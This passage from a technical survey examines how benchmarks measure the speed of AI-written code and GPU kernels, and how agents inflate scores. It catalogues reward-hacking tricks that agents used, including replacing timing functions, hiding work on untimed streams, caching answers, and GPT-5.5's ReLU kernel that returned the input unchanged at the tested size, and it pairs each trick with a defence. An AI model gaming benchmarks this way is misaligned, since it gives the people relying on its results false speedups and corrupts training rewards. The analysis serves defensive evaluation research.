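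The projects' maintainers accepted 57 percent of the fixes on which they or the agents reached a decision. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3 percent of the rejected cases. Maintainers accepted 51 percent of fixes with a performance test or benchmark and 58 percent of those without any change to the tests, a difference that could easily be chance. The project's history mattered much more. Maintainers accepted 33 percent of the speed fixes in projects where they had accepted at most 40 percent of agents' earlier proposals, and 84 percent where they had accepted over 90 percent. Acceptance would therefore be a poor substitute for a runtime reward.

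Qi and colleagues then ran their own timing tests on 30 of the accepted fixes. They alternated between the old and new code, with 12 launches of each at three input sizes. Eighteen fixes made the code at least 5 percent faster on the largest input and achieved any claimed speedup. Three made it faster but by less than claimed, six showed no clear gain, and three made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways missing from their descriptions. They chose fixes that were practical to rebuild and test, so these results do not give a failure rate for all agent fixes.

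The result sometimes depended on the input size. One fix to a Java library replaced a linear search with a binary search. The new search was 4.8 times as fast with 600 entries but 9 percent slower with the four entries in the fix's own test. It also failed to find an entry if the program had added the entries in descending order.

In a smaller pilot, the team tested 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and the claimed gain held up in six. This does not show that maintainers recognize bad fixes, because the pilot ran each version only three times, mostly on workloads an agent had written, and applied a different standard from the test of accepted fixes.

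The tests that came with the accepted fixes would rarely have exposed a missing speedup. They passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where they were run on it, and only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed because the old code was too slow. Copilot wrote one performance test for the build tool Rsbuild that allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation the old code did in about 41 microseconds. The test would still pass if the calculation became 2,000 times slower.

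## Stricter timing for GPU kernels: what it removes and what it misses

The Rsbuild test was too loose to detect a huge slowdown. GPU benchmarks have the opposite problem, since agents can produce huge speedups that aren't real. In 2026, four projects tried to make kernel scores harder to inflate. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* measures kernels against the limits of the hardware and protects its timer. KernelGuard screens entries to public programming contests. *KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers at Meta and Stanford, corrects KernelBench's baseline and tests kernels on hidden inputs. RealisticTritonBench times kernels inside the software that would use them.

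### Scoring against the hardware's limit

NVIDIA's researchers found that a kernel could be 10 times as fast as the PyTorch reference and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware requires. They therefore estimate the shortest possible runtime for each of their 235 tasks, which engineers call the speed of light (SOL). A program counts the arithmetic in the task and the data it has to move, divides each by the peak rate of NVIDIA's B200 GPU, and takes the longer of the two times. The score of a correct kernel is

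(T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)].

T_k is the kernel's runtime, T_SOL is the limit, and T_b is the runtime of a baseline that NVIDIA's agents have already optimized. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A runtime below the limit leads to an audit instead of a higher score.

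Like the earlier check, the audit misses moderate false gains. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds but hides 40 of them from the timer scores 0.83.

The limit can also be wrong. NVIDIA's program uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it can't detect unnecessary arithmetic in a task. For the KernelBench task that multiplies a diagonal matrix, it could count all the multiplications by zero, and a legitimate kernel that skipped them might then appear impossibly fast.

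To support the score, the researchers show that it correlates almost perfectly (0.98) with the share of the possible improvement that a kernel achieves. This correlation follows mostly from arithmetic, because with the PyTorch reference as the baseline, a kernel that achieves a share F of the possible improvement scores exactly 1/(2 − F).

### What each defence blocks

NVIDIA's agents made about 4,060 submissions while producing the baselines, and the harness rejected 589 of them (14.5 percent) as reward hacking. The table shows the false gains and the main defence against each.

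| False gain | Share of submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in a less precise number format than the task requires | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the functions that time the kernel | 3.3% | Checking the memory addresses of those functions before and after the run |
| Moving work to a stream that the timer does not record | 2.5% | Banning extra streams and waiting for all GPU work to finish |
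| Storing an answer and returning it in later runs | 1.6% | Copying the inputs to new addresses for each run |
| Using background threads or forked tasks, or skipping the work after the first correctness check | 0.7% | Counting threads, reviewing the code with a language model, and repeating the check with new random inputs |

The harness also accepts only ordinary, finished arrays as output. This blocks the trick from CUDA-L1's training in which an object delayed its calculation until after the timer had stopped.

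The most common category, lower precision, is also the most debatable, because it makes a kernel faster for its users too, and NVIDIA allows it if the result stays within tight error limits. Without this category, the rate would be 8.1 percent. NVIDIA does not report how many of the 589 rejections were false alarms.

A kernel can still reuse stored answers when the benchmark copies the inputs. The blog post *whats actually inside your gpu kernel benchmark number* (2026), by programmers who were optimizing a kernel for a GPU contest, reports that PyTorch reused memory so regularly that the copies alternated between two addresses. A kernel that stored answers by address could therefore still find them. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by shifting the data by another 256 bytes before every run.

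Some of these defences also hinder legitimate kernels. SOL-ExecBench's ban on extra streams rules out legitimate uses, which its developers accept because they expect extra streams to bring little benefit to large AI kernels. The blog's programmers had written a shortcut that skipped some setup work when an input's address had not changed, but it never took effect during timing because the harness changed the address every time.

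Stricter timing can add so much overhead that it hides differences between kernels. In February 2026, nataliakokoromyti's *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* proposed that a contest harness wait for the GPU after every call, to stop programs from doing the work of several timed calls at once. When a reviewer tried this on a known good kernel, its measured time rose from about 23 to 266 microseconds. If every kernel had the same extra 243 microseconds, cutting a kernel's time from 23 to 20 microseconds would show a speedup of only 1.01 instead of 1.15. The reviewer suggested checking instead whether a call's output changed after the call had returned, which added only about 14 percent.

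### Screening contest entries

*KernelBot* is a platform for GPU programming contests that opened in March 2025 and received more than 25,000 submissions in its first two competitions. Its evaluation code is public, so contestants and their agents can study it for weaknesses. They may have a strong incentive to do so, since one contest sponsored by AMD, the *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026), had a $1.1 million prize pool.

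*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes a three-part screening system for KernelBot. Fixed rules, initially written by experts, check the code for known tricks. A speed check rejects times that the hardware could not achieve. A language model with access to tools then looks for tricks that the rules don't cover. When the model is very confident about a finding, it becomes a new rule, which takes less compute to run than the model and is easier for people to inspect. However, a mistake by the model could also become a rule and repeatedly reject honest entries.

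The team deployed KernelGuard during three AMD contests. Hacks made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) before deployment and 152 of 40,998 (0.37 percent) afterwards. The whole period lasted 32 days.

Chance alone would not produce such a drop, because at the old rate about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacks. But these figures cover only detected hacks. If contestants learn that KernelGuard rejects a certain trick, some will stop cheating and others will look for a trick it doesn't recognize, and both responses lower the detected rate.

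There was also no comparison group. The contestants, tasks or stage of the contests may have changed at the same time, and a single agent that submits hundreds of versions of one exploit can change the rate. A better test would have experts read random samples of accepted entries from before and after the change. If they found no hacks among 1,000 later entries, the true rate among all later accepted entries would probably be below 0.3 percent.

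False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. If KernelGuard wrongly flagged one honest entry in a thousand, false alarms would account for about 41 of the 152 later cases. The public version of the detector, SinatrasC's *KernelGuard*, has a default setting and a strict one, which is meant to catch more hacks but will probably also flag more honest entries.

### A fairer baseline and hidden inputs

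KernelBench-Verified changes both the baseline program that kernels are compared with and the inputs that test them. The original baseline multiplies matrices in a standard 32-bit number format. Since 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have also offered TF32, a slightly less precise format that runs on special circuits called tensor cores and can be up to eight times as fast. A kernel that does little more than use TF32 looks like a major improvement over the original baseline, even though PyTorch users can switch TF32 on with one line of code.

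The new correctness check runs each kernel on the normal inputs and on three hidden variants, in which all values are multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The normal inputs for many tasks are random numbers between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 exploited this for ReLU. If the input had exactly the size used in the test, its kernel returned the input unchanged. This was the correct answer because ReLU changes only negative numbers, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the exploit. Testing on new sizes would not have exposed it, because the kernel ran a proper calculation for any other size.

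Seven models wrote five kernels per task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones. A speedup of 0.88 means its kernels took about 14 percent longer than PyTorch with TF32.

Most of this drop comes from the baseline. On the second level of KernelBench, where tasks often include matrix multiplication, TF32 alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs reduced it further to 0.85. On the first level, the hidden inputs reduced it from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 reduced it further to 0.90. A few extreme cases can visibly affect the first-level average. The speedups are geometric means, so one false speedup of 374 among 100 tasks raises the average by about 6 percent.

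GPT-5.5's second-level kernels had an average speedup of 1.63 in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the tensor cores, so the result of 0.88 doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't write fast kernels. The benchmark compares kernels with PyTorch running step by step, and a compiled baseline would probably be harder to beat on many tasks.

Hidden inputs also catch honest mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which worked for small inputs but gave large errors when the values were tripled. But the researchers use hidden inputs only to check correctness. They time every kernel on the original inputs and sizes because they consider tuning for one size legitimate. A kernel like Gallego's carry-less multiplication example, which was correct everywhere but slow on larger numbers, would keep its full speedup.

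### Timing a kernel inside a serving system

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't time the kernel separately. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models for users. In each task, a model writes a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and the harness installs it in the original software.

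A separate program then sends requests to the system, as a user would, and measures how long the first token (a word or part of a word) and each later one take to arrive. Moving work to another stream or thread no longer hides it from the timer, because the work still delays the tokens. The kernel also can't replace the clock, which runs in another process. A kernel that returned stored answers would soon corrupt the model's output, and a separate test checks the model's accuracy.

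One possible gap is that speed and accuracy are measured in different tests. A kernel that could detect which test was running might do less work when only speed is measured. This concern is inferred from the design, and the published results do not include a test with agents told to cheat.

A kernel succeeds if it does as well as the human expert's version on the unit tests, does not reduce the model's accuracy, and reaches at least 98 percent of the expert version's speed on both timing measures. On average, the five tested models passed all unit tests on 43 percent of the tasks but succeeded on only 19 percent. One kernel passed every unit test but added numbers in an order that varied between runs. The small rounding differences built up over many layers and thousands of steps, and the language model using the kernel did worse on a set of school mathematics problems.

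As with the KernelBench kernels that did not speed up training, a single kernel may hardly affect the whole system. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled seven AI workloads. In the language models, only 9 to 17 percent of the runtime went to operations that new kernels could plausibly improve, because expert-written libraries already handled the rest. If a kernel accounts for a share s of the runtime and becomes σ times as fast, the whole program saves

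s × (1 − 1/σ).

The timings in RealisticTritonBench varied by about 1 percent between runs. A kernel that accounts for 3 percent of total run time would have to become 1.5 times as fast to save that much. A kernel with the same share could also take 68 percent longer than the expert's and still meet the 98 percent threshold. Timing the whole system is a good final test of whether a kernel is useful, but it would be a weak training reward for most individual kernels.

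### Cold and warm caches

Before every timed run, SOL-ExecBench overwrites 256 MB of GPU memory with zeros, which pushes the previous run's data out of the L2 cache, the large cache shared by the whole GPU. *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* explains that this matches applications that supply new inputs for each call, so the kernel has to fetch them from main memory.

But neither a cold (cleared) cache nor a warm one is always realistic. Inside an AI model, a kernel often receives data that the previous kernel just wrote, so part of its input may still be in the cache while the model's stored weights are not. The choice of cache state can change which kernel measures as faster, because reading the same data several times may add little time with a warm cache but a lot with a cold one.

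KernelBench-Verified uses three warm-up runs and ten timed runs and does not describe clearing the cache. An uncleared cache would hardly affect the timing of its largest tasks. The ReLU input, for example, has about 1.6 billion numbers and takes up more than 6 GB, far more than any GPU cache can hold.

The state of the cache also affects the speed-limit check. The limit is calculated for data read from main memory, which on a B200 supplies at most 8 TB per second. Reading 40 MB at that rate takes 5 microseconds. With a warm cache, a legitimate kernel could finish sooner than that, so a harness that uses the limit to flag suspicious results needs to clear the cache first.

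### Clock speeds and a mistaken retraction

GPUs change their clock speed more than ordinary processors do. *Benchmarking with Vulkan, or the curse of variable GPU clock rates* (2026) describes an idle graphics card whose clock had dropped to 300 MHz, far below its usual speed. If a harness pauses between trials, the clock may fall during the pause and still be rising when the next trial starts.

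Agarwal and colleagues tried to time kernels carefully by writing their own loop, which waited for the GPU to finish and then left it idle before the next trial. The GPU's clock speed dropped while it was idle, which led them to retract a real speedup. They later switched to KernelBench's timing function, with a cold cache, five warm-up runs and 100 trials.

This was one of ten measurement errors the team found in 19 experiments, and two of the errors hid real improvements. The team exposed four of the ten with a simple precaution: running a handwritten kernel they knew to be good through the whole process and checking whether it passed. Most defences against reward hacking check only for gains that are too large, so they would not detect a harness that rejects good kernels.

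A GPU that runs without pauses heats up and may slow down to stay within its power limit. OpenXLA, a compiler project, suggests spacing several experiments out over time and running only a few iterations in each, which makes the test longer. This works only if each experiment includes enough warm-up for the GPU's clock speed to recover.

SOL-ExecBench locks the GPU clock at 1,500 MHz. Repeated runs then agree more closely, but the locked speed may differ from the speed in normal use. Locking the clock also changes the balance between arithmetic and memory access. Suppose that at 1,500 MHz, one kernel spends 10 microseconds on arithmetic and another spends 9.5 microseconds waiting for memory. The second is faster. At 1,800 MHz, the first takes about 8.3 microseconds, while the second still takes 9.5 if the memory speed has not changed.

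A locked clock does not make two machines identical either. The programmers who found the alternating addresses also saw differences of about 25 percent between supposedly identical cloud machines. A new compiler setting appeared to save 14 percent until they ran both versions on one machine and found that the new version had run on a faster GPU.

### Model judges

Several systems also ask a language model to read the code. Tehrani and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 while fine-tuning their kernel-writing model. Their harness first checks that the program can reach the new kernel. GPT-5 then looks for known types of reward hacking and can report an unknown type. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a judge that also receives the estimated speed limit, so it can compare what the code seems to do with how fast it runs.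 The paper also reports that once one attempt had gamed the harness, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit, which makes it important to catch the first one.

KernelBench-Verified provides a small test of language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 independently reviewed the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both corrections, and both flagged the same six as hacks. People then read the six and cleared two, which were only tuned to a fixed size. The other four had passed on all the hidden inputs. One false alarm in three is acceptable if a person reviews the result, but it would be a serious problem if a training system automatically gave flagged kernels zero reward. The audit also doesn't show how many hacks both judges missed.

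Another way to limit tampering is to restrict what the model can edit. *Xe-Forge* (Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel system in which the model can edit the kernel but not the code that creates the inputs and runs it. This prevents the model from shrinking the task, but the kernel can still be wrong or too narrowly tuned.

### Gains too small to look suspicious

Two false speedups from Agarwal and colleagues' experiments show how the size of a gain can affect whether people notice an error. Both kernels were for the softmax task, in which each row of 393,216 outputs must add up to 1. One kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast as the baseline, which the team recognized as physically impossible. The other had a speedup of 1.741, and for two days the team considered it their best result. It applied softmax separately to 384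 pieces of each row, so every row added up to 384.

Both passed KernelBench's correctness check because the right answers were about 0.0000025 and the check allowed an error of 0.01, a weakness METR had found in 2025. An automatic screen for cheating also missed them because it looked for forbidden library calls and they made none. The hidden inputs of KernelBench-Verified would not fully solve this problem. Its check accepts errors of up to 0.001, and the correct softmax values are far below that for all four kinds of input, so a kernel that returned only zeros should still pass. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure error relative to the size of the correct answer and check properties such as the sum of each row.

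A layout gain of 3 percent would be even harder to detect, because the kernel's answers are correct and nothing in its code looks suspicious. The gain would not break a speed limit or a contest rule. It would raise the score more for a kernel already near the limit. In the SOL-ExecBench example with a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, the score would rise from 0.50 to about 0.52 for a kernel that matches the baseline, and from 0.83 to 0.86 for one that already takes 60 microseconds.

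Locking the clock and averaging 150 runs reduce the noise that might otherwise hide such a gain. SOL-ExecBench also moves the input data between runs, which averages out some effects of their position. But it moves the data in steps of 256 bytes, so their alignment with smaller blocks of memory never changes, and the compiled code keeps the same internal layout.

In RealisticTritonBench, the gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. If the kernel accounts for 10 percent of the runtime, making it 3 percent faster saves only 0.3 percent overall. A real improvement of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

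The link-order experiments used CPUs, so it is unclear how often code layout produces gains of this size on GPUs. Researchers could test this by building the same kernels with different layouts, timing them on several GPUs of the same type, and checking whether the kernels' ranking changes.
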